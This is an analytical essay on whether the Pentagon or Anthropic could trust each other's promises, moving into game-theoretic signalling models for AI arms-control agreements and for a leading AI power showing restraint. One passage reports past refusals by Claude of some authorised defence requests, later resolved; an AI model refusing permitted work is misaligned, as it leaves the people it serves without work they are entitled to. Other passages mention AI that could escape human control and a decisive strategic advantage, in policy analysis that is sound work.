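The department saw the dispute as being about who decides how the military uses Claude, since officials, unlike a company, answer to the president and the public for the conduct of war. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

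The appeals court's majority took a similar view. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat reported, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to prevent authorised work. The department could point to Claude's past refusals of some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, as reported in PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved these problems.

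The department also has to plan for needs it cannot foresee. Amodei himself wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. If an enemy fielded them first, the department would not want to have to renegotiate a contract before responding.

To Anthropic, the same clause looked like a warning sign. A department with no plans for the two uses would seem to lose nothing by excluding them in writing, so its refusal suggested that it wanted to keep the option. The word "lawful" did not resolve this concern. Amodei gave the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, at a scale that legislators did not have in mind. He also objected that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He said Anthropic had offered to work with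 the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

The department could have used the first of these arguments against Anthropic, which was risking its defence business over a ban that it could not enforce and that covered conduct the department said it had not planned. Each side could ask why the other cared so much about a right that supposedly made no difference. Both probably believed that it did make a difference, because the wording would determine which of them needed the other's permission if plans changed.

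### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting, and amended it on 2 March. The table compares Anthropic's position with the wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes, consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
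| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Means of checking | Contract terms, with no direct view of use | Cloud access only, OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

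The weapons clause adds little to what the department's own rules already forbid. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes to them would not loosen it. The published wording partly supports this, because it gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but it gives none for the phrase about human control. OpenAI relies more on the cloud-only limit, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement does not allow.

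OpenAI got surveillance terms close to what Anthropic had asked for. The first version barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which TechRadar pointed out left room for mass surveillance. The amendment of 2 March covers commercially bought data, which was Amodei's own example. But it prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so data collected by accident may fall outside it. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

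### Which explanations fit

Room for bargaining fits the evidence worst of the innocent reasons for over-asking. If the department had wanted only that, it could have accepted Anthropic's offer before the deadline. Instead it gave up a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities". Its refusal showed resolve, though less than it would have if the department had had no alternatives. But its position was not completely fixed. Lin found that the department kept pursuing a contract after the blacklisting and told Anthropic, "we are very close here."

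Michael has since described a much more practical need. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If the limits were that broad, the demand hardly exceeded what the department needed, since a defence ministry needs both. But Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and held out over two. Michael may have had the earlier terms in mind, or he may think that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict much of the department's other work.

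Principle and precedent better explain the department's refusal. Hegseth objected to a supplier's veto, his January order applied to every AI contract, and OpenAI's agreement keeps the general permission for lawful uses while tying most of its limits to existing law. An example with invented numbers shows how much the reason for a refusal affects what a company can infer from it. Suppose a company is 80 percent sure that the department has no plans for the two uses, and thinks that 90 percent of departments with such plans would refuse to exclude them. If only 10 percent of departments without plans would also refuse, a refusal lowers the company's confidence that there are no plans to 31 percent. If 70 percent would refuse because they reject supplier vetoes on principle, its confidence falls only to 76 percent.

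However, a department that wanted to use AI for mass surveillance might also write a general clause, so applying the rule to all suppliers doesn't prove that the Pentagon's intent was innocent. The rule may also have grown out of the dispute with Anthropic, since the department made its demand to the company in the autumn, before Hegseth issued his order.

The amendment for OpenAI is better evidence against a hidden plan for mass surveillance. Suppose 60 percent of departments without such a plan would have signed it, but only 30 percent of those with one. The company that was 76 percent sure there was no plan would then be 86 percent sure. If the amendment's qualifications are broad enough that a department with a plan would sign just as readily, the company's estimate should not change. OpenAI also says that the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and was not planning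 it, which is useful testimony, although OpenAI has a contract to defend.

Fear of an unreliable supplier is harder to reconcile with the OpenAI agreement. OpenAI kept full control over the safety systems around its models, including the right to update the classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. It therefore had at least as much practical ability to block a task as Anthropic did. The department may have trusted OpenAI more not to use that ability against it. In California, according to Lin, the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that Anthropic's hostility in the press had made it untrustworthy.

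The sanctions went well beyond what the department needed to protect itself from an unwanted supplier, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials argued that the department had announced its conclusion before carrying out the review the law requires. The appeals court's majority rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. On either view, the sanctions are much better evidence of how the department treats a supplier that resists it than of what it meant to do with Claude.

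### The developers' common line

Anthropic's two limits had support among its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed them. OpenAI's own limits also cover high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring, and the company described its limits as generally shared by several leading developers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacity on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

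This support did not become a joint refusal. Refusing together resembles the assurance game, in which a developer can reasonably hold out if it expects the others to do the same. A developer that holds out alone loses the contract, and the military gets a model elsewhere. Hegseth made this point to Amodei when he mentioned his other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement three days later confirmed it. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

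OpenAI says it signed partly to calm relations between the department and the developers. It asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government it opposed the designation. This did not end the blacklisting. OpenAI restated its three limits in July and backed legislation on the riskiest military uses, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. A law would bind every supplier, so no developer would have to rely on its competitors to refuse the department's demand.

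### The missing drafts

Much of this depends on documents that outsiders have not seen in full. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release their contract, so the comparison rests on the passages OpenAI chose to publish. Court papers show that Amodei and Michael were exchanging drafts until 4 March, but "very close" could mean that only one phrase was in dispute, or it could have been a negotiator's attempt to keep the talks going.

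The most important unknown is whether the department ever offered Anthropic the clause on purchased data that it gave OpenAI on 2 March. If it did, Anthropic turned down most of what it wanted on surveillance, and the dispute was mainly about weapons or who has the final say. If it did not, the department gave OpenAI a limit that it had withheld from Anthropic, and its reason probably had more to do with Anthropic than with any plan to watch Americans.

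## How a party shows that it would keep an agreement

Anthropic could learn little from the Pentagon's statement that it did not plan either of the disputed uses, because a department with such plans would probably have said the same. Governments that promise each other that they will limit training runs face the same problem. Most of the research on solving it comes from economics and the study of war and arms control.

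### Why both types make the same promise

In the payoff example, suppose the rival will restrain itself if convinced that the party is security-seeking, and race otherwise. A security-seeking party gets 4 if it convinces the rival and 2 if it does not, so the rival's trust is worth 2 to it. An exploitative party gets 3 for racing against a restrained rival, 2.5 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race. If it convinces the rival, it will race and get 3 instead of 2, so the rival's trust is worth 1 to it.

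A party that would keep the agreement and one that would break it both promise restraint, because each wants the rival to believe it and loses nothing by promising. A statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false, is called cheap talk. The promise should therefore not change how much the rival trusts the party.

Cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides want nearly the same thing. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much it can convey. To apply their model to an incident alert, suppose one government sees how severe an incident is, from 0 to 10 with every value equally likely, and reports it to another. The receiver wants its response to match the severity, but the sender wants the response to be one point stronger. The receiver could not trust exact figures, because the sender would add a point, the receiver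 would start to subtract it, and the sender would add more.

On a severity scale from 0 to 10, the sender can honestly say "minor" when the severity is below 3 and "serious" when it is above. The receiver responds with the midpoint of each range, 1.5 or 6.5. At a severity of 3 the sender wants a response of 4, halfway between the two, so it prefers to say "minor" below 3 and "serious" above. With a finer scale, it would have a reason to exaggerate. If it wanted a response 2.5 points stronger than the receiver did, the receiver would learn nothing even from these two words.

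An alert channel can therefore be useful between governments that distrust each other, as long as they want roughly the same response to an accident. A promise to keep to a training limit lacks this shared interest, because exploitative and security-seeking parties both want their rival to believe the promise. Trager's costless threats were informative because making them was dangerous, but a promise of restraint does not carry that danger, since it invites the response that both types of party hope for.

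### What a separating signal has to cost

A costly signal is an action whose drawbacks make it less attractive to a party that does not intend to keep the agreement. If only one type of party, sincere or insincere, sends the signal, it is a separating signal and reveals the sender's type.

In the example, a security-seeking party will give up as much as 2 to gain its rival's trust and an exploitative party will give up as much as 1, so any sacrifice between 1 and 2 separates them. If the sacrifice is 1.5, a security-seeking party makes it and ends up with 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from a mutual race. An exploitative party would end up with 1.5, so it does not make the sacrifice. Both types will make a sacrifice below 1, but neither will make one above 2, so in that case the rival learns nothing from the absence of a signal.

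The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who asked in 1973 how employers could judge the ability of workers they had never seen at work. Employers can see how much education a worker has. Even if education teaches nothing useful, it can separate abler workers from less able ones because it costs the abler ones less. The textbook chapter *Signalling* calls this difference in cost the key to the model. In the treaty example, both types pay the same amount, but their gains differ.

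A sunk cost distinguishes security-seeking parties from exploitative ones only if the security-seeking parties gain more from being trusted. If racing alone were worth 5 to an exploitative party instead of 3, trust would be worth 3 to it, and it would be willing to sacrifice more for that trust than a security-seeking party would. A large sacrifice would then show only how much the sender wanted its rival to believe it.

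The sender also has to think its signal will work. Suppose there is only an 80 percent chance that a convinced rival would restrain itself, since the rival may be exploitative too. A security-seeking party that sends the signal and then restrains itself can expect 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the signal is worth 1.2 to it. An exploitative party can expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so the signal is worth 0.8. The range of separating costs shrinks to between 0.8 and 1.2, and it disappears when the chance falls to two thirds, which is the trust threshold. A party that was already unwilling to risk restraint therefore has no reason to send a signal of this kind.

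### Four kinds of signalling cost

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divided costly signals into two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they bear them at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they do not follow through. His main example of tied hands was audience costs, the penalty a leader faces at home for breaking a public commitment.

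Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two kinds differ in two ways. One cost comes now and falls on the sender in any event, while the other comes later and depends on what the sender does. Crossing the two distinctions produces two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
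|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | A government pays for an international inspection centre before the talks begin |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | A government binds itself to fund the centre every year for ten years |
| Reducible | Now, but it can offset the cost by keeping its word | A developer leaves a deposit that it gets back after a year of compliance |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A developer signs contracts that make it pay a large penalty if it exceeds a training limit |

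Unlike sunk costs, installment costs are still to be paid, and the sender may stop paying them. Quek points out that an installment-cost signal may need the support of a tied-hands commitment, such as a penalty for missing a payment.

Besides a deposit, a reducible cost can be early spending on something a party will need if it does what it says. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. The preparations would have reduced the harm of a war to the United States, which made its threat to fight more believable. A government that promises to limit training could similarly install monitoring equipment in its data centres before the treaty requires it.

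Tied hands can secure an agreement without revealing anyone's type. Suppose a party that promises restraint and then races loses 1 from its payoff. An exploitative party then gets 2.5 from keeping the promise and 3 − 1 = 2 from breaking it, so it keeps it. It also prefers making the promise to a mutual race, which would give it only 2. A security-seeking party makes the same promise, so the rival still does not know which type it faces, but it can safely restrain itself. Any penalty above 0.5 has this effect.

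This is commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, says scholars had often confused it with signalling before Fearon separated the two. The difference matters after a breakthrough like the one described earlier. Once racing alone is worth 5, a penalty of 1 no longer stops the exploitative party, and the rival will have learned very little about what that party wants from its years of compliance.

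Experiments suggest that people respond to these costs, though not always in proportion to their size. Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, only a high cost made a signal more credible than one with no cost. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports that, in a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how leaders and the public judged a state's resolve. These studies are mainly about threats, however, so they are weaker evidence on promises of restraint.

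### Kydd's small first step

When two parties doubt each other, any single signal large enough to convince may be too risky to send. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how they might still begin to reassure each other, meaning to signal convincingly that they are security-seeking. He found that trustworthy parties can do this if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

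There is good reason to expect this condition to hold. Both types of party lose if they hold back and their rival takes advantage, but an exploitative party that holds back also gives up the chance to take advantage of its rival, a chance that a security-seeking party does not want. The condition could still fail if security-seeking parties were much more vulnerable than exploitative ones, as a small country might be facing a large one.

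In Kydd's model the parties meet twice, and the first round can have lower stakes than the second. For AI, the first round might be a system of shared tests and the second a limit on training runs. Suppose each side has 50 percent trust in the other, which is too little to support the limit, and the first round is worth half as much as the second. Both security-seeking and exploitative parties get 0 if they restrain themselves while the rival races. Each side treats restraint in the first round as proof that the other is security-seeking, and racing as proof that it is exploitative.

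A security-seeking party does better on average by restraining itself in the first round if its rival is equally likely to show restraint or race. If the party restrains itself and its rival does too, it gets 2 now and 4 later, for a total of 6. If the rival races, it gets 0 now and 2 later, so restraint averages 4. If the party races against a restrained rival, it gets 1.5 now but loses that rival's trust and gets 2 later, for a total of 3.5. If both race, it gets 1 now and 2 later, for a total of 3, so racing averages 3.25.

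For an exploitative party, racing in the first round is also worth 3.25 on average. If it pretends to be security-seeking, it has an even chance of getting 1.25 in the first round and 3 later, and otherwise gets 0 and then 2, for an average of about 3.13. It therefore races, which reveals that it is exploitative. After the first round, two security-seeking parties know that they can accept the limit.

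The result depends on the size of the first step. If the shared tests were worth a quarter as much as the limit, an exploitative party would gain more by pretending to be security-seeking. If they were worth three times as much, a security-seeking party would not take the risk. The table uses the same payoffs to show which first steps separate the two types at different levels of trust.

| Trust on each side | Smallest first step that separates | Largest first step that separates |
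|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% of the second | 200% of the second |
| 30% | 19% of the second | 55% of the second |
| 10% | 5% of the second | 12% of the second |

Kydd concluded from this pattern that security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at first. His model supports that claim in principle. But at 10 percent trust the parties have to aim for a very narrow range, and neither can see the other's payoffs. Sceptics call this the Goldilocks problem. Acharya and Ramsay's model, in which small doubts lead both countries to race, does not contradict Kydd's, because the countries in it can exchange only cheap talk.

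Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985. He regards the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as the first important costly signal that Moscow wanted security rather than expansion. The treaty abolished a class of land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many of them as the United States did. The risk was tolerable because the Soviet Union still had many other nuclear weapons, but a government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep those missiles. Larger steps followed, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, deep cuts in conventional forces and the decision in 1989 to let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall. An expansionist government would have lost a great deal by taking that last step.

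In Kydd's account, Soviet concessions created trust in the West. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, stress a change on the Soviet side. They argue that accepting verification (inspection and other checks on compliance) was itself an act of trust, because it left a state vulnerable, and that it reflected a new view of the opponent. If so, Gorbachev already trusted the Americans to some degree before he sent the first signal that Kydd considers important. Kydd's model allows for this, since even a small step requires some trust, but it does not explain where that initial trust comes from.

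### What happened in the laboratory

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. The computer paired players at random and made each one either security-seeking or exploitative. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

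In the second round, a security-seeking player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. For exploitative players, the first two amounts were swapped. By the formula used earlier, the trust threshold was one half. First-round payoffs were set at six levels, from a fifth of the second-round payoffs to twice as much, which made 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how sure they were.

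The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice as much. Players' trust rose more after a costlier signal. Two security-seeking players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

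The model predicted that every pair of security-seeking players would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations, but fewer did. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate at any stakes was just over 40 percent. When initial trust was two thirds, the rate peaked at 54 percent. When it was one third, between 60 and 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, so initial trust mattered more in practice than Kydd had claimed.

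Some of this caution could have been sensible, since a player who expects others to make mistakes has reason to hold back. To check, Yoder and Haynes calculated the best choice given how people actually played. Security-seeking players whose best first-round choice was to cooperate still defected 43.4 percent of the time. In one combination, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and defecting earned 65. In conditions that favoured cooperation, players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent.

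Offensive realists hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Yoder and Haynes deny that rational states must reason this way, but think some people may. They found that some players assumed the worst and others did not, which suggests that the outcome of a negotiation may depend on who is negotiating.

Officials may reason better than students playing for small sums, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. Unlike the players, real negotiators can also talk. But the players knew the exact payoffs and odds that their partner was security-seeking, and negotiators over AI know neither. On balance, I expect reassurance to be harder outside the laboratory.

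### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

Negotiators often need to show both resolve and restraint. A threat works only if the other side believes that giving way will prevent the punishment, so even a party pressing a demand has to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why reassuring the other side tends to be harder than showing resolve.

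Changes in power make good behaviour less informative. A state growing stronger has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because hostility could provoke others into stopping its rise. In the early 2000s, some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated with institutions led by the United States. A rising state's threats remain informative, because a state willing to fight today will probably be more willing when it is stronger.

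Honest signals of restraint also tend to burden honest parties more than signals of resolve do. A state that intends to carry out its threat loses nothing by tying its hands, because it will never have to back down. The weapons it buys to show its resolve will be useful if war comes. But a state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. Tying hands is also less reliable for promises of restraint, because a public that distrusts the rival is unlikely to punish a leader for breaking them. Yoder cites experiments in which these audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear at all.

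The third difficulty is working out what a signal is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national prestige, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A state with threatening aims will attribute its behaviour to whichever motive worries its rival least, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of Germans. In open bargaining, a state usually does better by saying what it values most. In the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

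The same ambiguity can make a compatible state look hostile. In the late 19th century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries found that they largely agreed on the wider questions that mattered to both.

Yoder infers the difference in cost from the signals scholars have discussed, and he says it is an empirical question how often states use each kind. He does not think reassurance is impossible. One remedy he mentions is for the worried state to take limited precautions whatever its rival does. A hostile rival then has less to gain from pretending, because it will face some opposition either way.

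### Signals sent at home

Governments also show what they are like through choices that don't involve their rivals. In 1981, President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2023) opens with that episode, and its experiments show that many domestic choices affect a leader's reputation abroad. Some may matter as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis.

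Domestic policy can also reassure, and it avoids part of the difficulty in Kydd's model. A distrustful government hesitates to cut arms first because the payoff depends heavily on whether its rival cuts too. The payoff from a domestic reform depends much less on the rival, so a government that wants the reform anyway can make it, even a large one, even if it expects nothing in return.

Gorbachev's reforms fit this description, and some of them came before the INF Treaty. In 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the release had impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. The number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. When Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in late 1987, journalists noticed that she gave his internal reforms almost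 as much weight as the arms talks.

This complicates Kydd's reading, because Western trust was already rising when the two sides signed the treaty. It does not refute his reading, since the reforms removed no missiles and a reformed Soviet Union could still have threatened its neighbours. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers believe some costly signals and not others because they look for leaders who risk their own position by giving up some control over domestic politics. Gorbachev did this in 1988, when he secured popular elections at lower levels of government.

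A domestic choice is informative only if it tends to accompany a particular aim abroad, and liberal reforms are not the only choices that do. For example, American officials became more willing to work with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, when he cracked down on communists in 1958.

A government might show that it would keep an AI safety agreement by passing a law that makes its own country's developers test their models for signs that they could escape human control. Suppose a security-seeking government gains 1 from such a law whatever its rival does, because it fears an accident. It would pass the law even if it were certain that its rival would race. Suppose also that an exploitative government would lose 1.5 because the tests slow it down, and that the trust it might win is worth only 1. It would then have no reason to pass the law. But a government that wants to dominate its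 rivals may fear an accident just as much. If it gains from the law too, both types will pass it, and the rival will learn that the government is careful but not what it would do with a lead.

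## Why a country that leads in AI finds restraint hard to prove

How a government would use a lead in AI matters most if the lead is very large. Some writers expect that a country that develops far more capable AI before anyone else would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals and keep that position. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could lower that risk by demonstrating restraint, which here means being willing not to use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

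### What costly signals could do in 2023

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, was an early attempt to apply costly signals to AI. It sorted AI policies by the four kinds of cost. A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands, for instance, while a licensing system or a large test facility is a sunk cost. Long-term accounting for the chips in data centres is an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. CSET mainly feared that competing governments and companies would misread each other and escalate by accident, so it recommended that officials practise signalling in exercises and in talks with competitors.

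Many of these policies have the same weakness as the testing law, because a government might adopt them whatever its aims. Patell and Guest similarly argue that research into getting AI systems to follow instructions is a weak signal if a government would have paid for it anyway.

The larger change since 2023 is in what rivals think they could win. CSET's brief dealt with military AI, democratic values and the release of language models, and it did not predict that one country would escape the need to deal with others in any of these areas. American leaders now describe AI as a contest for power. The administration's National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power", as CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* reports. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI,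 WINS!" Katzke and Futerman think Beijing and Moscow have reason to worry when Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Such statements are weak evidence of a plan to dominate anyone, since politicians are addressing voters and executives are addressing investors. But CSET warned that not all signals are intentional. A government that wants to prove its restraint has to overcome the impression these statements create.

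### A game about restraint

In Fearon's signalling games, a state tries to show that it would fight if challenged. Patell and Guest reverse this in a game where a leading state tries to show a rival that it would not attack once it could do so safely. The leader knows whether it is security-seeking or exploitative, but the rival knows only the probability of each.

The leader first chooses a signal, and can sacrifice as much as it likes to send it. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If the rival attacks, the game ends and both sides suffer losses from the war. If it does not, the leader is certain to obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and then chooses whether to use it against the rival.

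An exploitative leader gains a great deal from domination, unlike a leader that only seeks security. The rival would find being dominated worse than war, so it attacks if it is sure that the leader is exploitative and that nothing will hold the leader back. Both types of leader want to avoid that war, but the exploitative one would also lose its chance to dominate, so it will give up more than a security-seeking leader to look harmless.

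This reverses the condition that made sunk costs informative in the earlier example. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 10 to the exploitative party instead of 3, its gain from being trusted rises from 1 to 8, while a security-seeking party still gains only 2. A sacrifice of 5 would even be suspicious, because only an exploitative party could gain from making it.

The table gives Patell and Guest's result for each kind of cost.

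| Kind of cost | Can it reveal the leader's type? | Can it stop an exploitative leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | No | No |
| Installment | No | No |
| Tied hands | Only in a special case | Yes, if the penalty at least equals the gain from domination |
| Reducible | Only in the same special case | Yes, if the forfeited deposit at least equals that gain |

Installment costs fail, as sunk costs do, because the leader incurs them whether or not it attacks. Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they make attacking less attractive than holding back. In the shared example, the exploitative party gets 10 from breaking its word and 2.5 from keeping it, so the penalty must exceed 7.5. When the prize was 3, a penalty just above 0.5 was enough.

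As before, both types of leader accept a sufficient penalty, so acceptance does not reveal which type the rival faces. The exception is an exploitative leader that would rather go to war immediately than hold an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expects rivals to catch up. Such a leader might refuse a large enough penalty and so reveal its type. This case is narrow, and the rival would learn the leader's type only when war was about to start.

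### When the prize and the leader both change

Patell and Guest identify two main difficulties, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A signal sent today has to remain convincing after the leading country has become far more powerful, when the gains from attacking may far exceed anything that country has put at risk. A country whose economy AI had transformed might care little about losing a bond of many billions of dollars.

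Reputation has the same problem. States usually hold each other to their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but a dominant state might no longer care about future dealings. Patell and Guest share Yoder's doubt that voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, but they cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which reputational costs made assurances more believable. They still think these costs are probably too small to ensure restraint on their own, although even a dominant country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant.

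Rivals also face the type shift problem, which is that the leading country's aims may change before it gains the advantage. An election can replace the people who promised restraint, and those who remain may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals can infer little from an official's record about how that official would use it.

In the model, a rival will tolerate only a limited chance that a security-seeking leader turns exploitative. That limit is the rival's loss from preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 2 units from war and 10 from domination, it attacks when the chance exceeds 2/10, or 20 percent. It may attack even if it is certain that the present leader is sincere.

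This formula assumes that a leader whose aims have changed will attack. But a penalty large enough to deter a leader that was exploitative from the start would also deter one that became exploitative later, provided both value domination equally. The type shift problem is therefore most serious for signals that are only evidence of character, such as appointments and declarations. It can also undermine a penalty if a later leader wants domination more than the negotiators allowed for, or will take large risks to avoid paying.

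### What the United States could put at risk

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals use existing institutions. Washington could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike (an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation). It could also stop the defence secretary from withholding details of secret AI weapons programmes from most of Congress.

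Presidents have often found ways around such limits. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, and the Obama administration argued that air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities". A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no troops and be over in a day. New rules on AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

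Another proposal is to write restraint into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. The United States pledged in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, and developers could include that principle so that models would refuse to help with an attack that threatened another country's survival. But training does not reliably produce the behaviour that a specification describes, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training. A rival would also have to be sure that there were no secret models without the rule. The Pentagon refused to accept two exceptions in Anthropic's contract, which suggests that it would not welcome models that refused a much wider range of orders.

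Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable, which the third party would return only if the United States kept its promise. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an exploitative government could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using computing power as the asset. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

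Negotiators would still have to decide how many chips are enough. In the shared example, the chips would have to be worth more than 7.5 to an exploitative government when it decided whether to attack, and by then it might have many more at home. It might also take the chips back by force. The host could respond by destroying them at the first sign of an attack, which would force the United States to strike the host and the rival at the same time. I suspect few governments would accept chips on those terms.

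Automatic penalties would not depend on a host's courage. A device might cut the power to important military data centres when it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But an automatic penalty needs trustworthy evidence, and a rival could try to forge evidence of an attack to disable American systems.

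False alarms could make even a sincere government refuse the penalty. In Patell and Guest's model, a security-seeking leader can accept an enormous penalty because it never incurs it. If the penalty can be triggered by mistake, raising it makes the promise more believable but less attractive to honest governments. Suppose the penalty is 8, just above the 7.5 required. A security-seeking party gains 2 from its rival's trust, so a 25 percent chance of incurring the penalty by mistake would cancel the whole gain.

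### Removing the option to attack

A leading country could make an attack impossible, whatever it might gain or lose by attacking. Patell and Guest call such actions foreclosure guarantees. The United States could ensure that its AI systems never acquire the abilities needed to dominate a rival, or that they always refuse to use them. It could also build what the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.

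An active shield has to detect whether an attack is under way. Its owner could feed it false evidence of an attack to unlock it, while an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. In negotiations over the design, each side would have reason to favour rules it secretly knew how to exploit. A simpler restriction, such as making a missile disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, depends only on the missile's location. But any such restriction reassures a rival only if it covers enough of the arsenal and the rival can check that no unrestricted weapons are being built.

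Limits on AI systems are hard to design because general research ability is useful for both medicine and weapons. A model that refused to design weapons could still help invent a technology that someone else turned into a weapon. To prevent that, the United States might have to give up much of the science it wanted powerful AI for.

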